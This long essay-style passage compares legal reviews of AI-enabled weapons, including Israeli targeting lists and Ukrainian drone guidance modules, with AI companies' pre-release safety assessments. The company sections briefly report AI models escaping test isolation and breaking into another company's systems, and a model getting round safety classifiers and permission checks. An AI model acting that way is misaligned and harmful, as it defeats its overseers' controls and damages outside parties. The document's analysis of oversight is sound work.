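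Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore lead analysts to rely too much on the software if it teaches them what the software can do but not how it fails.

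Analysts would not necessarily do better without software, since unaided people also make mistakes. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Medicine offers strong evidence that an aid can improve human judgement, even when very few of the people screened have the condition. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The rate of false alarms was almost the same, and those using the AI had 44 per cent less reading to do.

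*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments across many tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, such as classifying an image.

The Swedish trial is the best model for what an army might attempt, but its doctors could check their results in a way that Lavender's users often cannot. A woman with a suspicious scan has further tests, which soon show whether it was a false alarm. After an air strike, often nobody establishes whether the dead man was a militant, and an army that counts him as one because he was on the list will never discover that the list was wrong about him.

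Even without that knowledge, the military could use its own records to count how often analysts reject a recommendation. If about one name in ten was wrong, as the reported sample suggests, analysts who caught the errors should have rejected about one in ten. If they rejected only 1 per cent, at least nine-tenths of the errors would have got through. A lawyer could ask for the rejection rate every month, and disclosing it would not reveal any intelligence source.

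## Ukraine's drone guidance and the review of later changes

A Ukrainian drone pilot may have only seconds to choose a target, whereas an Israeli analyst who doubts a name on a list can, at least in principle, spend another half hour on it. The pilot can also lose contact with the drone before it reaches the target. Ukrainian forces have therefore fitted some small attack drones with guidance modules that keep following the chosen target when the radio link fails. A module is a fire-control aid, so lawyers can review it together with the drone. But engineers keep changing the software as the war changes, so a review of an earlier version may be a poor guide to the current one.

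### The last few hundred metres

Most of these weapons are first-person-view drones, small quadcopters that carry an explosive charge and crash into the target. The pilot wears goggles that show video from the drone's camera. The radio link often fails near the end of the flight, because a Russian jammer is close to the target or the ground blocks the signal as the drone descends. Without a module, the drone will then probably miss.

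With a guidance module, the pilot flies towards the target, places a marker on it in the video and locks it with a switch. A small computer on the drone then searches each new frame for the patch that best matches the one the pilot chose, calculates how far that patch is from the drone's current heading, and sends steering corrections to the flight controller. It repeats this many times a second until impact, with or without a radio link. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, designed its TFL-1 module for roughly the last 500 metres of flight. Auterion, which announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, gives a range of up to a kilometre.

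Software can follow a patch of pixels without being trained to recognize tanks. Some modules add a trained recognition model, which marks likely vehicles to help the pilot select one. A model can also help the module find the target again after the target passes behind a tree. This second use raises more legal difficulty because the pilot may have lost the video feed by then, and the choice of vehicle depends on the model.

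The distance at which the pilot locks the target has legal consequences too. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. If the pilot locks at that distance and the link fails immediately afterwards, nobody can call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the target. Locking at 200 metres cuts the time without control to 8 seconds but gives the jammer longer to break the link before the lock.

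The pilot also sees much less detail at long range. If a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,280 pixels, a truck six metres long is about 15 pixels wide at 500 metres and about 73 at 100 metres. A pilot who locks on early may be choosing between shapes too blurred to identify. Testers should record how often pilots pick the wrong vehicle at each distance, as well as how often the module loses the right one.

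### Hit rates and combat footage

In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar writes that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

Other sources give a higher starting point. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 20 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones reached their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak soldier who flew such drones in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks that year that 43 per cent of his unit's sorties hit the intended target. A rise from 10 to 80 per cent would multiply the success rate by eight, but a rise from 43 to 70 per cent would multiply it by only about 1.6. The sources count different things, and none compares similar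 pilots attacking similar targets with and without a module. The modules very likely help, but nobody has shown publicly by how much.

A reviewer would also want to know how often the drone hit something other than what the pilot had selected, and how often the pilot selected the wrong target, but the published hit rates don't include either figure.

Ukraine has a large amount of material for training models. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022. Bondar describes developers training small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how often they retrain them. They probably do it in response to changing conditions more than on a fixed schedule, because Russian crews weld new cages onto their tanks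 and each season changes the background.

Combat footage is least likely to show how a flight ended when the guidance module was working alone, because the pilot's recording usually stops when the link fails. A second drone may film the impact, but not every time. The labels are also uncertain, since someone watching the video later may call a burning truck military because a drone attacked it. If the pilot was wrong, a model trained on that label will learn to repeat the mistake.

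### Ukraine's position on reviews

Ukraine has been a party to Additional Protocol I since 1990, so Article 36 binds it in wartime as well as peacetime. Its Ministry of Defence normally admits a new drone to service through codification, a procedure that gives the product a stock number and lets the state buy it. The government has simplified this procedure for drones during the war. Codification is a technical and supply decision and does not by itself settle whether international law would prohibit a drone's use, which Article 36 requires states to determine. Units also receive drones from volunteers and alter them in their own workshops, and a procedure tied to central purchasing can easily miss these drones and alterations.

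At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in early September 2026, Ukraine's delegate called the legal review of weapons "an emerging standard of international law", according to an unofficial, machine-made transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The delegate said reviews are especially important for technologies whose capabilities people do not entirely understand. The delegate also said that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none, but did not say which description fits Ukraine. Ukraine defended a separate clause on reviewing modifications as a safeguard against misuse. Its support carries some weight because it updates its drones so often that the clause would burden it more than most countries.

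### Which changes call for a new review

Under Buchan's test, a change requires a new review only if it is material. That is easier to judge for a gun barrel than for a model, because each retraining slightly changes all of the model's parameters. A more useful question is how the change could affect the facts the lawyers relied on.

A bug fix is the easiest change to review. If a module stops responding in cold weather and an engineer corrects the faulty line of code, the lawyers' findings about targets and civilians should still hold. Somebody has to confirm this, because a fix to the camera software might brighten every picture and so change what the recognition model detects.

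Retraining on new data is harder to classify because the module's errors may change even though its stated purpose doesn't. For example, engineers might add pictures of tanks under cages, and the new version might then mark metal-roofed farm sheds as tanks. The American rules, which require retesting largely for new operating states, could therefore miss the change. The size of an update doesn't show whether it matters, so the decision to re-review has to depend on test results.

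Adding a target class should always lead to a new review. If engineers trained the module to recognise pickup trucks, which both soldiers and farmers drive, even perfect recognition would not show whether a particular truck was a military objective. This problem hardly arises with tanks. Adding people as a target class would require entirely different trials, as with the rifle sight.

A module cleared for open fields in the east may be sent to a city, or a buyer may take it to another continent, without any change to its software. Either move changes the normal or expected use against which the lawyers judged the weapon, along with the share of vehicles that are civilian. Britain's practice of reviewing again after a change in use would cover this, unlike a rule that required a new review only when the version number changed.

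A system learns during use if it changes its own behaviour after soldiers switch it on, without engineers' involvement. Public descriptions of Ukrainian modules suggest that people retrain them between flights, but many trackers also learn during use on a very small scale. As the drone approaches, the target looks larger and its angle changes, so the software keeps updating the image patch it searches for. If a passing car fills part of the patch, the tracker may gradually switch to the car. This learning lasts a few seconds and is lost when the drone is destroyed, so testers can examine it in repeated trials. The problem would be much larger if each drone passed on what it had learned to the next.

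### An invented rule with stated triggers

Suppose lawyers have cleared a hypothetical module for use against tanks, armoured vehicles and military trucks, by day, in open country, locking on from no more than 300 metres. In 300 varied trials in which another vehicle crossed the target's path, the lock jumped to the wrong vehicle six times (2 per cent). The lawyers set a limit of 5 per cent on the true rate of such errors and attached the following rule to the clearance.

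| Change | Example | Before release | New legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Module no longer freezes in the cold | Repeat a short set of recognition and tracking trials | Only if results move outside the stated limits |
| Retraining | New pictures of tanks under cages | Repeat all the trials, including 300 crossings | If any limit is exceeded |
| New target class | Pickup trucks | Design new trials for the class | Always |
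| New theatre or use | A city; night flights; a 500-metre lock | Trials on local scenes or at the new setting | Always |
| Learning during use | Drones share what they learned in earlier flights | Test the full range of permitted learning | Before anyone switches it on, and before widening the range |

The rule for reviewing retrained versions has to allow for chance variation in test results. If testers see eight or fewer jumps in 300 independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is below 5 per cent, and the new version can be released. If they see nine or more, they send it to the lawyers for review. A version whose true rate was still 2 per cent would be sent for review about 15 per cent of the time, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. A stricter-sounding rule, requiring review whenever the new version scores worse than the old one, would flag an equally good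 version more than 40 per cent of the time.

Each update should also be compared with a fixed ceiling or with the last version that lawyers reviewed, never just with the previous update. If each monthly update may add half a percentage point, the rate can rise from 2 to 8 per cent in a year without any update triggering a review. Testers also need new scenes from time to time, because engineers who see the same 300 crossings every month will end up tuning the module to them.

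A wartime commander could reasonably object that Russian tanks with new cages will keep attacking while lawyers review the update. The old version also makes mistakes, and people die when a tank isn't stopped. The rule reduces the delay by sending most retrained versions straight to the troops after testing. If a version fails, units can keep using the last cleared one, provided someone has recorded which version is on which drone. The trials still take time, though, and a ministry that can't run 300 crossings in a few days will be tempted to avoid them by calling every update a bug fix.

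### Reviewing a weapon that learns in use

If a system learns during use, an engineer may never hand over a finished update. On a plain reading of Article 36, the reviewer would have to predict before deployment everything the system might learn in any situation, and find all of it lawful. This is probably impossible for all but tightly limited systems, because the enemy will create situations that nobody foresaw.

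Some lawyers and engineers therefore favour repeated reviews after deployment. Developers would monitor the system in operation, report how it has changed and correct it if necessary. The legal basis for this is good if a weapon that has learned new behaviour counts as a modified weapon, because whether it is a "new weapon" does not depend on whether a person or a program modified it.

The objection to reviewing changes after they are in use is that Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use. If a system learns something on Monday and lawyers examine it on Friday, they can stop it from acting on what it learned, but it may already have attacked people for four days in a way that nobody had reviewed.

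A series of reviews after deployment can still satisfy Article 36 if, each time, the reviewer assesses the system's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review, and finds all of it lawful in the expected use. This way, the system never behaves in a way that has not been reviewed.

This ties the timetable for reviews to the speed of learning. For example, a system might start with a decision threshold of 0.90 and be able to lower it by at most 0.01 a day. If the reviewer has found thresholds down to 0.80 acceptable, the next review must take place within ten days, or a separate program must stop the threshold at 0.80. The reviewer needs to be more certain when the legal risk is greater. A drone that learns to save its battery needs little supervision, but one that learns which vehicles to attack may need limits so narrow that the learning is of little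 use.

The same reasoning separates harmless improvements from changes that need legal review. A gun that learns to aim further ahead of a moving target does the same task more efficiently. If it also learns to fire when the target is near civilians because it hits more often then, the risk to civilians has grown and the earlier review no longer covers it. Designers can forbid this second kind of learning even when it would improve the hit rate. Changes in how the system recognises civilians would be acceptable, as long as they actually improve recognition.

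The argument is sound, but it is easiest to apply when the system learns a single number. In a recognition model, a small change in the parameters can change some outputs a great deal, so limiting how far the parameters move doesn't give a lawyer a usable limit on *R*. The limits have to apply to what the system may do, such as where it may fly, when it must stop and ask an operator, and which objects it may never attack. Even the limit on which objects it may attack is only as reliable as the model that recognises them.

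Review also becomes harder in practice if each drone learns from its own flights, because 1,000 drones soon become 1,000 different systems, some of them in places no lawyer can reach. Researchers have worked on systems that test themselves and report when they have changed enough to need a review. But these self-tests share some of the weakness of the alarms for unfamiliar pictures, which work only for the kinds of change their designers anticipated. For now, it seems much safer to collect the drones' footage, retrain one model centrally and test it before release, which is close to what Ukrainian developers appear to do.

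### Lessons from cyber weapons

Military lawyers have already dealt with frequently changing weapons in the form of cyber tools. In their 2025 article for the Lieber Institute, Vestner and Borgesano point out that forces usually tailor a cyber tool to a particular operation or target and may have to modify it often, even during hostilities. Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding restatement by international lawyers of the rules on cyber operations, a tool needs a new legal review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that don't alter its operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano would apply this standard to AI, but they accept that it is hard to separate significant changes from minor ones in practice.

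Their more original suggestion is that a military lawyer who advises the commander may be enough to conduct the review, without a full procedure at the ministry. Germany conducts legal reviews of cyber tools alongside the planning of an operation and combines them with the duty to take precautions. In a drone unit, a lawyer near the front could similarly examine a retrained module together with the place where the unit plans to use it.

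The comparison works well for speed but less well for scale. A lawyer reviewing a tool built to disable one network can study that network, but a guidance module goes to thousands of drones, and a lawyer with one brigade will not see the mistakes it makes with another. That lawyer is also unlikely to have the test data or much freedom to refuse approval just before an attack. A better division would leave the module's error rates and permitted targets to a central review and let the field lawyer decide whether a given operation falls within them. Vestner and Borgesano themselves want more diligence for systems that learn, because the results of learning may be unpredictable.

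### The Geneva text from December to September

States have been trying to write shared rules on these matters in Geneva, through the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers only autonomous weapons, so it would probably exclude a drone that just follows the vehicle a pilot has locked. The group's chair explained on the last day of talks that the test is "what a system is capable of doing", according to a United Nations transcript. A module that can also pick a new target for itself might therefore be covered even if the pilot never uses that feature.

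Four of the December clauses bear on reviews:

- States should conduct legal reviews in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of such weapons, and the draft encourages a voluntary exchange of practice, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.
- States should review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.
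- States should make sure they understand a system's capabilities and limits, through testing and evaluation that includes "realistic simulations" of its use.
- States should ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

The last clause addresses learning during use more directly than anything in Article 36. It allows a tracker to adapt its picture of one chosen truck, since the truck remains the target, but does not allow a system to learn to attack a new class of vehicle. Türkiye later stated for the record that it interpreted the paragraph on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human had authorised beforehand.

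UNODA lists a further version of the text dated 5 June 2026 and a draft final report that the chair circulated on 7 July. When delegates debated that report in early September, its wording on the duty to review was firmer than in the December draft. The December draft had listed reviews among the things states "should" do in addition to their legal obligations, whereas the September text used "must", followed by a reference to each state's obligations under international law. The September text also referred to "substantial" rather than "significant" modifications and no longer included the word "realistic" in the clause on simulations.

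The chair circulated another revision on 3 September. It used "material" throughout because, he explained, terms like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. He also changed the paragraph on legal reviews to take account of varying national obligations. The revision kept reliability, predictability and traceability among the qualities that states should be able to expect of a system, but dropped explainability. Chile and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to that omission, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. Their objection matters for recognition models because testers can measure how these models behave far more easily than they can explain it.

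The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Earlier that day, Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, said that "must" reflected existing obligations and bound each state only to those it already had. On that reading, the stronger verb adds nothing for a state that Article 36 does not bind. It adds little for Ukraine, which Article 36 already binds, beyond a clearer reference to modifications.

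The talks also dropped a paragraph that would have attached consequences to a failed review. The December draft required states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that forces cannot use lawfully, with narrow exceptions. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September because some delegations would not accept "shall", and a weaker verb risked diluting existing law. Austria later complained, in the preparatory meeting transcribed as United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute.

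### Objections to "significant" and to simulated tests

In March 2026 the campaigners had asked the group to delete "significant". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots warned that the word invited "unnecessarily permissive interpretations". A developer who wants to avoid delay can always call an update insignificant. Without the word, the clause would have covered nearly every retraining, though not every bug fix, because it would still have applied only to modifications that affect targeting functions or anticipated effects. A product retrained monthly would need twelve reviews a year, and Britain, with three reviewing lawyers, could not do that for many products.

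Britain replied by proposing "material", which its delegate called more familiar in legal review practice. Mozambique also thought the word clearer. Some delegations wanted to merge the clause with the one on new weapons, which Ukraine opposed, though it was willing to see the clause rewritten. Researchers from Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested asking for "continued compliance with international law", which would keep the later review as broad as the first.

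"Material" is probably the best of the three adjectives, since lawyers have at least used it before. But an engineer couldn't use any of them to decide whether a rise in wrong locks from 2 to 3 per cent matters. States could settle that by fixing triggers in each clearance, as in the invented rule, and they could compare their triggers under the clause on exchanging practice. Britain saw this exchange as the main value of the paragraph on reviews, because it could build confidence in the standards that other states apply. The exchange will work only if states share something specific. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data, but states can share their triggers without revealing either.

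Stop Killer Robots argued that realistic simulations can give only an indication of how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, and that more complex systems could not be reliably tested this way. Vestner and Borgesano, who are more favourable to testing, also consider reality particularly difficult to reproduce in a simulation of AI or cyber tools.

Ukraine took nearly the opposite view, calling evaluation in realistic simulations a pivotal part of any review of AI and adding that the simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Mexico and Australia wanted "realistic" back in the text for similar reasons. Britain doubted that simulations were always necessary and proposed to require them only "when necessary", since other tests might establish the same facts. The researchers from Utrecht and the Asia-Pacific Institute would have started from the purpose, assessing performance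 in "representative and anticipated" environments, and treated simulation as one means of doing this.

Their wording is the most sensible, because it requires the test's designers to show that the test resembles the war. The campaigners are right that a good score in simulation cannot clear a learned module by itself, but a bad score is still useful. A simulator can stage 10,000 crossings with different vehicles, angles and light, and testers can then repeat the worst cases with real drones. Ukraine is unusually well placed to check its simulators against recorded flights, but the recordings lack the final seconds after a lost link.

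### The outcome of the review conference

The September report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The legal news site Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block negotiations because the Convention works by consensus. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

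The delegates instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

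States like Ukraine that are already parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons whatever the group produces. A new instrument could still help them by settling when an update counts as a new weapon, and it could also apply to states that have never accepted Article 36. Even if the group finishes on time, that will take until the end of 2028. By then, engineers will have retrained today's modules many times.

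## AI companies' assessments before release

The companies that build general-purpose AI models also have to decide whether to release products that keep changing, and they publish much more about those decisions than defence ministries do about weapons. Their assessments look mainly for severe dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and are not legal reviews. The companies set most of the thresholds themselves. But like a ministry reviewing a targeting aid, they have to rely on tests to decide whether to approve a learned system. Both kinds of assessment can apply to the same model, since Anthropic's Claude has run inside Maven.

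### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During research, OpenAI's engineers train a model without internet access because they cannot yet rely on it to behave as intended. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's chat system and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, the company runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and publishes the results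 in a system card. OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July, when models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 policy on severe risks, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The group can also ask for more evaluation before a release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

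The policy has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. In September OpenAI rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The rating required stronger safeguards but did not bar the model's release.

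OpenAI also has legal duties under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how it meets them. The severe harms the framework covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Its four risk categories are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI must write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification.

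OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a reactor.

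### The evidence in an Anthropic system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, released on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

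The section on biology and chemistry shows how the company uses two thresholds to get from test results to a decision. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon.

Some of the tests run automatically. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic regards scores above 0.80 as notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and get past DNA suppliers' screening. It met all five criteria for only one of ten viruses, and Anthropic doubts that this test is very informative about success in a real laboratory.

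Human experts also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists thought it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Reviewers also found guessed doses and errors of scale.

Anthropic treated Fable 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold and judged, "with some uncertainty", that it had not crossed the higher one. The company released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic ran most of the tests and made the final determination, drawing partly on outside testers' findings.

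The card covers seven areas, including cybersecurity and the model's own welfare, but not military targeting. A lawyer reviewing a version of Maven that includes Claude could learn a lot from the card about how the model behaves under pressure, but not how often it repeats an outdated claim that a school is a barracks.

### The two processes compared

OpenAI compares safety cases with practice in aviation and nuclear power. A comparison between safety cases and legal weapons reviews has to rely mainly on inference from how each process works.

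| Feature | Legal weapons review | Company assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Article 36 for its parties; national policy for some others | Company policy, plus Californian and EU law |
| Trigger | Study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon | Training, internal use or release of a powerful model |
| Standard | International law that binds the state | Capability thresholds and a judgement about remaining risk |
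| Reviewer | Usually government lawyers, with technical advice | Company staff, with some outside testers |
| Possible outcomes | Approve, modify, restrict or stop | Release, add safeguards, limit access or hold back |
| Re-review | After a material change to the weapon or its use | When the justification for accepting the risk weakens |
| Record | Usually secret | System card, published at release |

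Neither military lawyers who review weapons nor AI companies' internal reviewers are independent of the organisation that wants the product. But Britain's reviewing lawyers work outside the armed services' chains of command, and military lawyers can appeal to law that their ministry did not write. OpenAI's advisory group, by contrast, consists of company leaders applying company policy.

### What companies could borrow

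The duty in Article 36 begins when a state studies a weapon, and an equally early duty would suit AI companies. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible for the July breach was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A review held just before release would therefore never have examined it. States often fail to start weapons reviews early because their lawyers first see a product after an outside supplier has trained it. AI companies' reviewers work for the same organisation as the people training the model, so early review should work better for them than it has for armies, especially if they follow Buchan's suggestion of a light review at first and a thorough one later.

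Weapons lawyers also judge a product against a stated expected use. Parks could list a handful of uses for a shotgun, but nobody could list every use of a model that writes software, answers medical questions and summarises intelligence. A company could still list the high-stakes uses it has tested and those it has not. If Anthropic had not tested Claude for ranking targets, for example, the Pentagon would have that in writing. The record of weapons reviews suggests that judging a product by its expected use works for narrow equipment and gets harder as the product gains functions. A statement of expected use should supplement tests for misuse rather than replace them, because it leaves out most misuse, which a state need not predict but which is an AI company's main worry.

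Conditions of approval have a mixed record. A written condition changes little if nobody verifies that people follow it, as the reported 20-second checks on Lavender's output suggest. AI companies can do better by building conditions into the product, as Anthropic does when Fable refuses certain biology tasks. Even built-in conditions can be bypassed. When employees used Mythos 5.1 internally, monitoring caught it getting around safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, which could still mean nearly 100 cases in every million. Companies could borrow from weapons reviews the idea that a condition binds the people who want the product, so that a sales team could not remove a safeguard without a new review.

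OpenAI already has triggers for re-review more concrete than anything in Article 36. For models covered by the EU rules, it will update its risk report if further training materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections materially increase the risk, or a serious incident occurs. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. But "materially" is no clearer here than it was in Geneva, and a company would need numerical limits like those in the invented rule for drone modules.

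OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Under this rule, a company that releases models often could skip every update, while customers keep using the old model in new ways that the successor's report would not cover. Weapons reviews offer little evidence on how well requirements to reassess work, because states that require re-reviews do not seem to publish how many they conduct.

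A weapons review can end a project, which is the strongest power a reviewer can have. There is very little public evidence of reviewers using this power, partly because secrecy hides both refusals and approvals. At OpenAI, lawyers oversee changes to the governance framework and check that the company complies with it, while leadership decides on releases.

Giving those lawyers a veto would help if a release broke a statute. But most decisions depend on questions that statutes don't answer, such as whether a virology score of 0.87 is too high. The safety reviewers or a regulator would need to hold the veto over those decisions.

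### What they should not copy

Few of the states with a treaty duty to review weapons are known to do so, which is a warning about relying on duties that nobody enforces. AI companies' practices are uneven too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade companies on safety, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Its reviewers also identified the industry's move into military work as an emerging risk. The grades are only the reviewers' opinions, but they let customers compare companies. There is no such comparison of states' weapons reviews. OpenAI now supports mandatory national safety rules and two California bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors.

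Keeping results secret would be a step backwards for the companies. On 11 November, two days after Anthropic released version 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) published *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long critique of its system card. He objected sharply to the company's judgement about how far the model could automate research. He may be wrong, but Anthropic has to defend its reasoning in public, whereas a ministry with a classified review does not.

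OpenAI's recent attempt to bring in outside evaluators shows that self-review is hard to give up. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

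OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. This access improves on testing a finished model from outside. But outside assessors learn about quietly dropped tests by talking to staff, so a company that controls those conversations keeps some control over the findings.

### What weapons reviews could take from system cards

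Ministries could start by keeping a dated list of corrections to their weapons reviews, which would help later reviewers even if it stayed classified. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication and listed the changes at the front. Most were small, such as the wrong model's name on some charts. Anthropic made a more substantial correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a published argument about the risks of an earlier model. The company clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. A similar mistake in a weapons review, such as treating a trial of the detector as a trial of the whole rifle sight, could invalidate the approval.

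System cards also include unwelcome and unclear results. Anthropic published the chemist's score of 0 alongside the higher ones. It classified a test of the model's ability to run influence campaigns as "inconclusive" because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Weapons lawyers need that category too, because a programme office that can only choose between pass and fail will be tempted to count an uninformative trial as a pass.

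OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out. A ministry could similarly assume that a targeting aid fails in any condition where the evidence does not show that its error rate is within the limit. If the limit were 5 per cent and the aid had completed only 15 error-free trials in snow, the reviewer would prohibit its use in snow until it had completed about 60 without error. This rule makes the organisation that can collect the evidence responsible for providing it, though it could also keep a good aid from soldiers who need it.

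The safety case could give a review file a clearer structure. Suppose the main claim is that soldiers with a new sight will fire at no more wrong objects than soldiers with an ordinary one. That might depend on three other claims: that the trials resemble the expected battlefield, that the soldiers in them were typical users, and that the software on the issued rifles is the version tested. Readers can challenge each claim separately, and reviewers are less likely to be overconfident about the main one. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of the three supporting claims, the chance that all are true could be as low as 85 per cent, because the 5 per cent chances of error can add up.

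Outside evaluators are harder to bring into a ministry than into an AI company, because the data are secret and an enemy could exploit the results. Security clearances solve part of this problem. A cleared team from a university or an allied government could choose its own test scenes, talk to the engineers and publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the approval. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication, which a ministry would also have to settle. Such a team would be most useful where independent reviewers have been lost, as at the Pentagon, whose central test office has been cut by half.

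None of this requires a ministry to publish its error rates. Anthropic itself issues its periodic risk report in redacted form.

### Limits of the comparison

A general-purpose model has millions of users the company doesn't know, some of them hostile, so AI companies test what a determined criminal could do with it. Weapons lawyers review products that have a few uses and are operated by people under the state's command, so they mainly consider how a soldier who follows orders would use them.

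OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to get results from it. But a targeting aid's score is more likely to overstate its performance, because real battlefields are usually messier than test ranges. A cautious weapons reviewer therefore assumes that the aid is less reliable than it appeared in testing. A ministry would be making a serious mistake if it read a supplier's high capability scores as evidence of reliability.

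The standards also differ. The rule against attacking civilians binds a ministry regardless of its preferences but sets no error rate, while AI companies have numerical standards that they can change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework and pausing its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI was tightening its controls, and a fast-moving technology needs rules that can change, but a competitor's release could lead a company to loosen its controls. The Californian and European rules limit this freedom somewhat by requiring a company to publish a framework and justify material changes, though the company still writes much of the content.

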